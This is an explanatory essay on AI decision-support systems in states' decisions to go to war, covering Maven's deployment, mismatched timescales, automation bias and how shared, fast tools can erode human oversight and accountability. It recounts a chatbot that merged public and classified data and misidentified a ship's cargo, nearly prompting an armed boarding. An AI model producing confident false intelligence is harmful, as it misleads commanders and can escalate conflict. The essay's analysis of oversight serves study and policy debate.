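# AI decision support in military and political decisions to use force: its spread and its mismatched timescales

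## How states decide to use force and where AI decision support enters

An AI decision-support system is software that uses machine learning to analyse data and offer assessments, predictions or recommendations to a person who decides. Armed forces have used computers in this role since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the change from early systems, which followed decision trees that specialists wrote by hand, to current ones, which learn patterns from large bodies of data. Current systems sort satellite images, propose targets and draft briefings, and some of their output goes into the intelligence that presidents and prime ministers use to decide whether to go to war. They produce this output in seconds, while the staffs, cabinets, parliaments and courts responsible for checking such decisions need anything from minutes to years. It is still an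 open question whether wide use and this difference in speed together weaken control over the decision to start or escalate a war, partly because much of the evidence comes from wars that are still under way.

### Going to war and fighting one

The resort to force is a state's decision to start an armed conflict or military intervention. A head of government usually makes this decision, and the United Nations Charter forbids the resort to force except in a few cases, chiefly self-defence and action authorised by the Security Council. The conduct of war covers later decisions, such as which radar site to bomb. Officers make most of these under international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and prisoners and limits how armies may fight.

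Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, argue that research has concentrated on the battlefield, meaning autonomous weapons and programs that recommend targets, and has neglected the war-room. A finding that officers barely look at the targets a program proposes is weak evidence of how a cabinet would treat a predicted invasion, because the stakes, the time available and the number of rival advisers all differ. The two settings do overlap, since an order that looks purely tactical to the officer who gives it can escalate a crisis or conflict, making it more violent or wider.

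AI can enter a state's resort to force through automated self-defence or decision support. Ashley Deeks drew a similar distinction in Lawfare, between autonomous systems that lead a state into conflict and AI that changes how its leaders decide, when she introduced *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018). In automated self-defence, a system starts a forceful response under rules people set in advance, without a human decision in the particular case. Erskine and Miller give the examples of an automatic reply to a cyberattack and of uncrewed submarines or aircraft from two states that react to each other until shooting starts. In decision support, software informs the people who decide at the time, and the difficulty is how much they can find out about its advice before time runs out.

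### One decision, from sensor to head of government

Suppose a state's satellites photograph armoured vehicles leaving their barracks near a disputed border, while its listening stations pick up a change in the neighbour's radio traffic. There is far too much raw material for analysts to read, so software sorts it from the start. Image-recognition models mark the vehicles and language models search the intercepted messages. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a commercial platform from the American data company Palantir. It merges feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship transponders and social media, and alerts users when the data meet a condition they have set. Wood and colleagues also caution that journalists tend to repeat Palantir's marketing without testing it.

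The analysts now must judge whether the vehicles are on exercise or preparing an attack. AI can warn them by flagging departures from the normal pattern, and it can also be used to predict attacks. The Chinese firm MizarVision claims it tracked the American build-up "months in advance" of the operation to capture Venezuela's president, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but the firm does not disclose its data sources. Erskine and Miller cite reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power, and Silicon Valley contractors working with US special forces, have tested tools for anticipating an adversary's attacks.

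The analysts' assessment goes to the military staff, who turn it into options such as reinforcing the border, mobilising, striking first or waiting. Software can generate and rank courses of action, and a language model can write the briefing. Senior commanders then advise the political leadership on what the adversary can do, which options are realistic and what each would probably lead to. They draw heavily on professional judgement and intuition, but a system could offer them numerical estimates instead. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) identifies two questions from the just war tradition that seem most open to such estimates, namely whether a war has a reasonable prospect of success and how probable escalation is. Renic disputes the optimism about using AI to answer them.

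At the highest level, a head of government decides with a few ministers and advisers, and they must also consider alliances, legality and what the public will accept. In some states the legislature also takes part. Germany's parliament must approve armed deployments abroad, but American presidents have often used force first and justified it to Congress afterwards.

Each handover shortens the material, and qualifications tend to drop out. An image misread at the first stage can reach the cabinet as half a sentence in a confident summary, with nobody present aware that a model was involved. If the intelligence agency, the military staff and the minister's own adviser all rely on the same platform, this shared dependence means that one fault can mislead them all, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) worry about small effects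 on many people along the chain rather than a leader who declares war on a machine's recommendation. The small effects are much harder to trace.

### How the software produces an answer, and why a plausible one can be wrong

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, a program feeds it examples, measures the error in its answers and adjusts the values to reduce that error. A model trained on thousands of pictures that people have labelled "missile" or "not missile" scores a new picture by its resemblance to the labelled ones. A language model learns from text in much the same way, by predicting which piece of text comes next, and it answers a question with a likely continuation. Older rule-based software always gives the same output for the same input, and an engineer can read its rules to see why. *Decisions, Decisions,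 Decisions*, a study with commentary from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), points out that a machine-learning system builds its own rules, which makes its failures harder to foresee in testing.

This procedure does not guarantee that an answer is true. Developers also train models on feedback that rewards correct answers, and newer models invent less, so Erskine and Miller overstate the problem when they say that language models "always make things up" and are sometimes right by coincidence. But a false answer can read as smoothly as a true one, so good prose is poor evidence of accuracy. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, lists further difficulties in war: data about combat are scarce, systems tend to fail in settings unlike their training data, and no amount of data can remove the uncertainty in questions such as what the enemy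 will do. Assaad and Williams imagine a model that learned an adversary's habits from civilian data gathered in peacetime and is then used in its first real crisis, just as those habits change.

The rarity of attacks makes this worse. Suppose a neighbour prepares an attack on one day in a thousand, and a warning model catches 99% of those days but raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Over 100,000 days, the model would raise 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. About ten in every eleven alarms would be false, even though the model's makers could truthfully call it 99% accurate.

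### What AI has done in such decisions so far

In January 2026 Assaad and Williams wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody was using AI decision-support systems in resort-to-force decisions except indirectly, through intelligence collection and analysis. A month later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recounts that American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled command and intelligence platform, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven was used here to conduct a war, not to decide whether to start one. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that these systems do not address whether faster and heavier strikes bring victory, which is close to the question a leader faces before going to war. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a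 bigger risk* reports that Israel had spent years using AI to sift intercepted intelligence before its war against Iran, which is an example of the indirect use Assaad and Williams described.

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that in spring 2026 an intelligence report circulated through the US military about a Chinese vessel in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes what happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of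 an intelligence report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that commanders took the report as accurate. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials rechecked the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

The story comes from four unnamed sources and one newsroom. A Defense Department official declined to comment on specific intelligence reports for *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026). One source said the episode "almost started a war," which is a guess about how Beijing would have reacted. These retellings mention commanders and officials but no head of government.

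The statement by Assaad and Williams still holds as far as public evidence goes, though governments keep such things secret. But the word "indirectly" now covers more serious cases. An error in ordinary intelligence work nearly led to the armed boarding of a ship from a country outside the war, an act on the border between fighting one conflict and starting another. More tools are also becoming available. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the US department announced agreements with eight companies to run advanced AI on its classified networks, partly to "augment warfighter decision-making". The announcement shows that staff will have these tools, but not that anyone uses them in deciding whether to go to war.

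### Oversight, accountability and trust

The officials who reopened the ship report were exercising oversight, the ability of people to check, question and stop a decision before or while it takes effect. Accountability is the duty of identifiable people or bodies to explain a decision and bear its consequences, mostly afterwards. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats wrote to the defence secretary to ask, among other things, whether AI had helped select the target. Nearly nine months after the strike, O'Connor reported, the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry. A state can have oversight without accountability if officials check a decision thoroughly but leave no record of who approved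 what, and accountability without oversight if responsibility is clear but nobody had time to question the decision.

Governments often promise a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each action before it happens, as when an officer confirms every strike. The AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf, speaking on Democracy Now!, called the resulting distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons superficial in practice, because people under pressure tend to approve a system's recommendations. The ICRC describes how design can lead to this, as when one system merges many steps that people used to perform separately and leaves the user only to accept or reject the result.

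Khlaaf's point depends on automation bias, the tendency to follow machine advice when it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. The analyst who passed on the chatbot's claim about the cargo seems to be an example, although haste or poor training would have produced the same result. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject machine advice when it is right. For example, a general might dismiss a correct warning of attack because no one can explain how the model arrived at it. Assaad and Williams treat too much trust and too little as the same kind of failure, since both come from not knowing how reliable a system is. The usual remedy is to train people on realistic cases until their trust matches the system's record, but decisions to go to war are too rare and too varied to provide those cases.

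### How long each part takes

Three intervals help compare the speeds. The decision window is the time between a usable warning and the last moment at which a decision can still take effect. Review time is the time a person actually gets to examine one machine output before acting on it. Data age is the time since a piece of information was true or since anyone last checked it.

The firmest published figures are for the fastest decisions and come from targeting. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports a military objective of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, and quotes the American commander in the Iran war as saying that work that once took hours and sometimes days now takes seconds. At the slow end, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) was still urging states to use United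 Nations exchanges in June 2026, eight years after Deeks and colleagues raised the question of AI and the use of force. The other entries below are rough estimates.

| Process | Order of magnitude | Example or basis |
|---|---|---|
| Machine output | Seconds to minutes | The hourly objective that Vision of Humanity reports |
| Staff review | Minutes to days | Less where commanders set a faster pace |
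| Crisis decision | Minutes to weeks | Minutes after a missile warning; thirteen days in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 |
| Legislative scrutiny | Days to months, or longer | Some states set legal deadlines; the Minab findings remained unpublished after nearly nine months |
| Data refresh | Seconds to years | Seconds for a live sensor; possibly years for an entry in a target file |
| Model replacement | Months | Erskine and Miller note new versions of language models in rapid succession |
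| Training of staff | Weeks to years | Weeks for a course; years for a commander's judgement |
| Law-making | Years to decades | Human Rights Watch on the exchanges of June 2026 |

A system can answer in two seconds using a record that nobody has checked for years, and users cannot judge the record's age from the speed of the answer. Press accounts blame outdated intelligence, among other failures, for the strike on Minab. Assaad and Williams describe a subtler problem, in which one recommendation combines data from many sources with different and unknown delays, so it does not show the situation at any one moment. A supplier may also replace a model before staff have learned where the old one fails.

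A missile's flight time or the pace of a mobilisation limits how long leaders have to decide, and fast software does not by itself shorten that time. Faster sorting of information at the bottom of the chain could leave leaders more of that time to think. But it could equally push all sides to act sooner, for fear that the other side's software is just as fast. The ICRC expects time compression to matter for leaders' decisions too, where the response to a machine's analysis can avert or escalate a conflict.

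## The argument that spread and mismatched timescales weaken oversight

Speed alone cannot explain a loss of oversight. A pocket calculator works faster than a finance minister without weakening the minister's control of the budget. The argument must also show how the software's speed and spread leave officials unable to check what they once could. Assaad and Williams, an engineer and a nuclear physicist at the Australian National University, explain this in detail. They treat an unnecessary resort to force as a safety failure and look for its causes much as they would after an accident at a plant.

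### Three kinds of complexity

They trace the danger to three kinds of complexity. One, interactive and nonlinear complexity, comes from the number of connected parts in a system. Ten components form 45 possible pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the parts roughly quadruples the ways an error can pass from one to another. The symptom may appear far from the fault, and engineers may need more time to find the fault than a crisis allows.

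Software complexity comes from learning, which makes it hard to predict a model's outputs or reconstruct how it reached them. Assaad and Williams add that a system's unexpected behavior stays within its purpose and capabilities. A program that ranks border incidents may rank them very badly, but it cannot fire a missile unless someone has connected it to a weapon.

Dynamic complexity, which covers the speed and scale at which AI develops and spreads, bears most directly on timescales. Sensors in one country can feed a program in another that serves users in a third, and when a sensor fails, the people who rely on it may be too far away to notice. AI also spreads between uses, as when a dataset that one organisation made for one purpose ends up in another organisation's system, often with poor documentation. Technology companies send much of their data labelling to workers in Kenya, India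 and the Philippines, who may know little about the region in the images they label. Assaad and Williams cite Lavender, which Israel has used to identify targets in Gaza, as a military system that drew on data labelled for civilian use.

The inputs to a single assessment also arrive with different delays. One sensor reports every second and another once a day, while an intercepted conversation must first be translated. Training data cover a past period, so after a coup or a change of alliances, a model keeps applying patterns from before it. Developers release new systems faster than safety engineers, regulators and lawyers can write controls for them, so a review may cover a version that users have already replaced.

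Little of this is unique to AI. A typed briefing also mixes this morning's news with last year's assessment, and its author may not say which is which. Software could do better because it can record the date of every input, but the problem remains when designers leave those dates off the final page.

### An imagined system for warning and planning

Assaad and Williams invented a system that would advise leaders directly on the resort to force, drawing partly on the Cuban missile crisis and on the missile alarm that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged to be false in 1983. It contains three groups of models:

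- Warning models watch networks of sensors for missile launches, weapons fire and heavy traffic on strategic routes. They have learned from labelled examples to flag departures from peacetime.
- Outlier models learn without labels. They search intelligence reports, news, policy papers and transcripts for anything that does not fit the rest.
- Planning models take the threat analysis that the other two groups produce and add maps, data on military resources and a record of the adversary's key movements. They then suggest ways of using force that should work.

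The leader sees the threat analysis as well as the suggestions, may ignore both, and has human advisers.

Suppose a neighbouring state disperses its missile launchers because it fears an attack. The warning models correctly report a change. The outlier models pick out an unusually harsh speech, and the threat analysis becomes more alarming. The planning models must estimate where the launchers are before they can suggest a strike. But their information about the adversary's habits dates from peacetime, so they may place the launchers at the bases they have just left. The leader sees a serious threat and a promising way to remove it. A strike would hit empty sheds and start a war with a state whose launchers had survived. Assaad and Williams warn of this kind of unnecessary and ineffective use of force, and call the lesson "untestable until the moment of such a decision".

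The plan uses the threat analysis as an input, so it cannot confirm the threat, but the layout could easily make the two look like separate pieces of work that support each other. An adviser who wanted an independent second opinion would have to go back to sources outside the system.

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that exercises and war games are crucial but insufficient, because no current model or simulation can capture the whole of nuclear command in a real crisis. The imagined system shows how a bad war could happen despite good sensors and a leader free to refuse, but it doesn't show how often that would happen. A cautious designer could also remove some of the system's flaws, for instance by training the planning models on past crises, although there have been few.

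### How old is a ten-second answer?

In a hypothetical example, a program takes ten seconds to recommend an immediate strike on an adversary's command bunker, and the recommendation depends on four inputs.

| Input | Data age | Assumed chance that it still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Radar track of an escort aircraft | 5 seconds | 99% |
| Translated radio intercept | 3 hours | 95% |
| Satellite picture of missile launchers | 2 days | 90% |
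| File entry on the bunker's location | 4 years | 60% |

The recommendation is only as current as the oldest input it needs, which here is four years old. Cutting the computing time from ten seconds to one would make it nine seconds more current. If the inputs fail independently, the chance that all four are still valid is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60, or about 51%, even though three of them are at least 90% reliable.

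The age of data matters only for things that can change. A four-year-old measurement of a hill is as reliable as a new one, and rechecking any input makes it current. A staff officer with twenty minutes should therefore look for the necessary input most likely to have changed, in this case the bunker's location, rather than consider the average age of the data. If a drone needs an hour to reach the bunker, nobody can check the recommendation within those twenty minutes, however quickly it arrived.

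### The argument in four premises

The wider argument about oversight does not depend on this bunker or on the imagined system. It has four premises:

1. Offices at several levels of command and government share the same tools, models or data.
2. The tools produce advice far faster than staffs, cabinets, parliaments and courts can examine it.
3. To check advice, people need time and information that does not come from the tool itself.
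4. To hold someone to account, investigators must be able to trace what each person and each tool contributed.

If all four premises hold, sharing removes the independent information that oversight needs, and the difference in speed removes the time for it. Many small contributions along the chain hide who did what, so accountability weakens along with oversight. Assaad and Williams do not present the argument in this form, and some of the premises warrant more confidence than others.

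### Do advisers really share their tools?

Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions about an adversary, and each errs 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on 0.1% of the questions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three repeat the output of one shared system, they are wrong together on 10%, a hundred times as often. When all three are wrong, the leader sees three advisers who agree, whether or not they relied on the same system. Even if the advisers copy the system on only one question in ten and think independently about the rest, they are all wrong on about 1.1% of the questions, eleven times the independent rate.

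Real advisers were never independent. Renic recalls that both Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly in February 2022, making the same mistake despite their opposite loyalties. The fair comparison is between advisers who share training, sources and assumptions and advisers who also share software. On that basis, the increase in joint error would be well short of a hundredfold, though it could still be large.

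Erskine and Miller give a reason to doubt that the most powerful states will share tools. The American intelligence community has 18 organisations, which together cost more than $100 billion a year and often treat each other as rivals. Each will probably build its own AI systems, and a president could receive competing machine-generated assessments during a crisis. Officials might instead merge the assessments into one document that keeps only what they have in common. Separate systems would reduce shared dependence, but somebody would have to compare several opaque outputs under time pressure.

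Separate systems can also use the same satellite pictures or commercial language model, so having many systems does not necessarily make them independent. A small state that buys one platform, or gets most of its intelligence from one ally, is more exposed to this problem. The premise about sharing is therefore fairly plausible for raw data and underlying models, but much less so for finished assessments.

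### Time scarcity, inherent and created

The argument must explain why advice that arrives early is not held until someone has checked it. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) gives two reasons. Time can be short because of the situation itself, as when a nuclear missile takes less than thirty minutes from launch to impact, or because people choose to work fast. The paper's example of the second is Israeli targeting in Gaza, where anonymous sources told reporters that superiors judged officers by how many targets they generated. This testimony concerns the choice of targets during a war, so it applies only by analogy to a cabinet deciding whether to use force.

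The distinction matters because a commander can end created scarcity with an order but cannot slow a missile. Competition blurs the distinction, because if two rivals each believe that the other will act on its software's advice at once, they create a deadline that neither can lift alone.

Many wars begin with no such deadline, because a state that plans an invasion usually picks the date and its leaders can postpone it. The American and British governments had months to examine their claims about Iraqi weapons before they invaded in 2003, and the claims were still wrong. Lack of time can cause oversight to fail, but it may not be the main cause in wars of choice.

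### The case that software improves deliberation

The same speed can also give a leader more time to decide. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) names short decision times and high stress as key features of a nuclear crisis. It argues that the risk of inadvertent escalation could fall greatly if AI in early warning and surveillance could lengthen the time for a decision. If a missile warning left 25 minutes and analysts needed eight to assess it, the leader would have 17 to decide. Software that did the assessment in one minute would leave the leader 24, about two fifths more.

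Amoroso and colleagues think this gain may be an illusion, because people must also check the software. They cannot tell from a high accuracy rate over many cases whether a particular alarm is real. The system may make errors that no human observer would make, and its opacity makes it slower to find out why it raised the alarm. In the example, three minutes of extra checking would still leave the leader four minutes better off, but ten would leave the leader three minutes worse off. Amoroso and colleagues give good reasons for doubt but no measurements, so it remains unclear whether the software gives leaders more time or less.

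Better options may help leaders more than extra minutes. Erskine's policy report *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* includes a brief on nuclear crises by Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, two scholars of international politics. They want leaders to exercise "security dilemma sensibility", which means staying open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear and that one's own actions helped cause that fear. Software could search past and current data for patterns that analysts overlook, such as a neighbour moving its launchers every time one's own forces held an exercise nearby. Wheeler and Holmes support their case with thought experiments about past crises, so it shows only what such a tool might do if it worked. They also warn that heavy reliance on data could crowd out the personal contact through which leaders come to trust each other.

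*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, predicts that AI will matter most by helping people think differently about escalation, risk and bargaining. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how conflicts escalate, but thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

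Erskine and Miller summarise a similar case for the commanders who advise political leaders. Software could narrow and rank courses of action, help commanders picture how each might unfold, and offset fatigue. American planning guidance already lets a commander who is very short of time have staff develop only one option. A tool that could sketch five in the same time would give the commander more choice, but only if there were time to review them all.

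Defenders of the technology can add that armies have used decision support for half a century. Assaad and Williams accept that today's worries resemble older ones about missile defence software, and reply that current systems are more capable and far more widespread. That is true, but their argument then depends on how widely the tools have spread.

The human record is also poor. Renic, who opposes most of these uses, calls it "dismal." Leaders have overestimated their chances for as long as there have been wars, and have started some wars out of revenge, fear or frustration. Any fair test has to compare how leaders decide with AI to how they actually decide without it.

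### Where the saved time goes

Leaders can spend the time that AI saves on thinking if an outside event fixes the deadline and an early decision brings no advantage. But if the first to move gains an edge, they may use that time to act sooner instead.

AI can strengthen or weaken that incentive. Benjamin Zala, in another brief in Erskine's report, suggests that pattern recognition could make a state more confident that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, which would give it less reason to use them early. Erskine and Miller list developments with the opposite effect, such as persistent surveillance that finds mobile missiles and better sensors that find submarines. These can make a government fear that it will lose its nuclear forces unless it uses them early.

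A second mechanism is volume. Software often produces more outputs rather than earlier ones, which leaves less time to review each one unless the organisation hires more reviewers. A team with forty working hours a day can spend an hour on each of forty outputs, but only three minutes on each of eight hundred. This pressure falls mainly on analysts and targeting staff, who handle a stream of items. A cabinet deciding on war faces only a handful of questions, so it is more likely to be affected indirectly, when it receives a summary based on outputs that more junior staff checked in a hurry.

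Renic argues that organisations must deliberately protect time, and compares military decision-making with the supply chains that broke in the COVID-19 pandemic because firms had kept no reserves. Some "slack", or deliberate inefficiency, gives people time to weigh legal, moral and political considerations when events prove the software wrong. But slack is a disadvantage if the enemy really is about to strike, so it suits planning an intervention better than responding to a missile alarm.

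### What extra time cannot fix

Erskine and Miller group the effects of AI on decisions to go to war under four "complications". Speed causes only part of the trouble they describe.

- **Displaced judgement.** Deterrence assumes that the other side's leaders deliberate, feel fear and can read a signal such as a warning shot. A state that leans on software may not behave as its rivals expect, which can cause escalation even if its own officials check everything.
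- **Deference and lost skill.** Automation bias, which psychologists have measured, is one danger, and the loss of abilities that users no longer practise is another. A week to think is worth little to a leader whose staff can no longer write an assessment of their own.
- **Opacity.** A state that cannot explain why its systems pointed towards war will struggle to justify the war to its citizens or to other governments.
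- **Changed organisations.** Software alters structures and chains of command. Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis argue that it could also make a state slower to learn from outside criticism.

Leaders can also spend their time on the wrong question, which is the core of Renic's objection to forecasts of success. A percentage chance of success depends on what counts as success, and wars have no built-in definition of it. For Ukraine, success might mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state, and each has a different probability. Analysts can count tanks and money, as the Global Firepower ranking does for 145 militaries, but they cannot count will, morale or luck. In Vietnam, American officials trusted statistics such as enemy body counts and badly underestimated how long their opponents would endure.

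Libya is the more troubling case, because a forecast of victory there would have been right. NATO's defeat of the Gaddafi government in 2011 was never in doubt, and Renic is sure that a capable system would have confirmed this. The country then collapsed. One could reply that somebody should have asked about Libya's prospects after the war, and that software might have helped with that question too. Human estimates of success are also just as vague as a system's. Renic's deeper claim is that numerical tools draw leaders towards questions with measurable answers, and towards action over restraint. He supports this prediction about behaviour with historical analogies, not tests.

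A system's forecasts of success in war are also hard to test statistically. Suppose it gave each of twenty wars a 70% chance of success. If that figure were exactly right, the number of successes would usually fall between ten and eighteen. A true chance of only 55% would most often produce eleven, which is within that range. No government will fight twenty comparable wars, so nobody can know how far to trust the forecast, however long they study it.

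### Blame without a traceable cause

Accountability involves both explaining a decision and bearing its consequences, and the premise about tracing applies much better to the first. A constitution can make a prime minister responsible for a war whatever the advice was. Assaad and Williams also reject the excuse that the machine was at fault, since people chose to build it, buy it and rely on it, and the person who makes the final decision remains liable.

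Decisions to use force are harder to explain when AI has influenced them. If a model only influenced an analyst's wording, an inquiry may find no single error to correct. Erskine and Miller describe work by Sarah Logan, a scholar at the Australian National University, on how Western democracies reconstruct such decisions. Investigators usually rely on minutes and other documents that officials produced as they deliberated. Logan expects AI to replace part of that record with uncertainty, and proposes borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law so that investigators can apportion responsibility without a full set of documents.

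Software could also improve the record, because it can log every query, source and model version, which committee secretaries do not. The log would help only if officials kept it and let someone outside their own office read it. Even a complete log would show only what the minister received and when, not whether the minister would have decided differently without the software's output.

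## Deployment records: who uses AI decision support, from field units to political leaders

Public records partly show whether offices at several levels share the same tools, because governments sign contracts, ask legislatures for money and often announce new software. The evidence is good for the American armed forces, patchy for their allies and rivals, and very thin for presidents, ministers and their advisers. The Maven Smart System, the platform that American forces used in the Iran war, is by far the best documented.

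Maven grew out of a project the Pentagon founded in 2017. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir has been the main contractor since. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reconstructs the system from public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documentation and *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Because most of the details come from people who built, bought or sold Maven, the paper is better evidence of what the system can do than of how well it works.

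### How Maven works

Armed forces collect far more data than they can examine. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's images. The data also arrives in incompatible formats. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

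Maven's first job is therefore data fusion, which means combining drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Manson reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to Maven in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown a good deal.

Image-recognition models then search the pictures and video for objects such as vehicles and mark each possible target on the screen with a yellow box. A person can confirm or correct the label. If the user selects a target, a recommendation algorithm lists the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and ranks them by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. All of this helps an officer decide how to attack a target, but the ranking does not address whether to attack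 at all.

A Palantir product later connected language models to the platform. One tool, Maven Threads, analyses documents that users upload. Another, Maven Agent Studio, provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information, and a third lets staff build new functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. They can also look for patterns across thousands of detections from the image models.

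This part of Maven is more directly relevant to decisions to use force than the yellow boxes are, because a cabinet in a crisis wants to know what an adversary intends. The public evidence for it is also the weakest. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield, receives proposed courses of action and chooses one to pursue, but the company was showing functions it still planned to build.

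### How many people use it

In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, as Albon reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024). A combatant command is a top-level headquarters that runs American military operations in a region or in a field such as cyberspace. A year later Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users.

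CSIS's figure of roughly 80,000 users for 2026 is extrapolated from the 20,000, using Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defence, gave official figures at a conference in September 2026, which Harper (2026) covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The last column below shows what Palantir's claim would predict from the May 2025 figure.

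| Date | Users | Basis | Doubling every six months would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 20,000 | Press reports | (starting point) |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | Mazol | About 50,000 |
| About May 2026 | About 80,000 | CSIS's inference | 80,000 |
| September 2026 | Over 100,000 | Mazol | About 127,000 |

The company's claim matches the January figure almost exactly. Growth may have slowed a little by September, although "over 100,000" could mean a higher number. Like the company, Mazol was promoting the system, and his total could cover only daily Maven users or everyone with an account.

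The growth reaches well below the big headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access across its enterprise*, reported that an expanded Marine Corps licence for Maven took effect on 1 October 2026. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that every command and organisation in the service can now use the system. DefenseScoop, a defence technology outlet, also reported that the Marines have made a new app for situation reports compulsory and will house it in Maven. These reports are routine accounts of where a unit is and what it is doing. Once units have to file them through Maven, they become users whether or not they want a machine's advice, and commanders further up may see the same entries.

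Training has had trouble keeping up with deployment. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, from the US Army, quotes Mike Clowser, the official in charge of the training plan, as saying that the system "is being fielded so fast" that instructors must deliver courses as quickly as they can. The army's standard course for operators is to last eight hours, which is probably enough time to learn the interface but hardly enough to learn when the models go wrong.

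At the top of the military, every combatant command uses Maven. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) describes its spread into logistics, readiness and budgeting. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told Croxton's outlet that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. CSIS also lists the Joint Staff among the users. The Joint Staff works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the president's principal military adviser, so documented use of Maven extends to one step below the political leadership.

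### The order to make it permanent

On 9 March 2026, ten days into the Iran war, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the defence budget. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the aim was stable funding. Feinberg moved oversight of Maven to the Pentagon's chief AI office within 30 days. He also wanted "AI-enabled decisionmaking" to be the cornerstone of the long-running effort to connect sensors and headquarters across all the services.

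Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* puts investment in Maven at $480 million in 2024, and the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling above $1 billion in 2025. Its budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network. These figures are a spending limit and a proposal, so they don't measure how much the military uses either system.

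According to a news report on ArcaMax, Feinberg's memo also promised rigorous testing standards and clear accountability for the system's performance, but there are reasons to wait for results. Tom's Hardware cites a Brennan Center report that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had halved the staff of the Pentagon's office for operational testing. In April 2025, government auditors found that the department still had no framework to guide the wider effort to connect its headquarters. Feinberg set a deadline of the end of September for making Maven permanent, but eight days before it, Harper still described the change as an instruction.

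One plan would bring Maven's output closer to the people who advise presidents. Frank Whitworth, as head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending combatant commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated". He added that the agency wanted to use it "for everything, not just targeting". Whitworth had a programme to defend, and his forecast does not show that the transmissions began.

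### Chatbots for everybody else

Most Pentagon staff, who do not pick targets, have a separate portal called GenAI.mil that offers commercial chatbots on the department's unclassified network. It started with Google's Gemini, and added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

One official who spoke anonymously for Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) had ordered subordinates to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it into the office, partly to force them to learn. Another complained that work which took 20 minutes at home with a private subscription took four hours on government systems, where it was impossible to build agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves). Yet in July a Pentagon team had been teaching sailors in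 Hawaii to build such agents, so access evidently varies a great deal.

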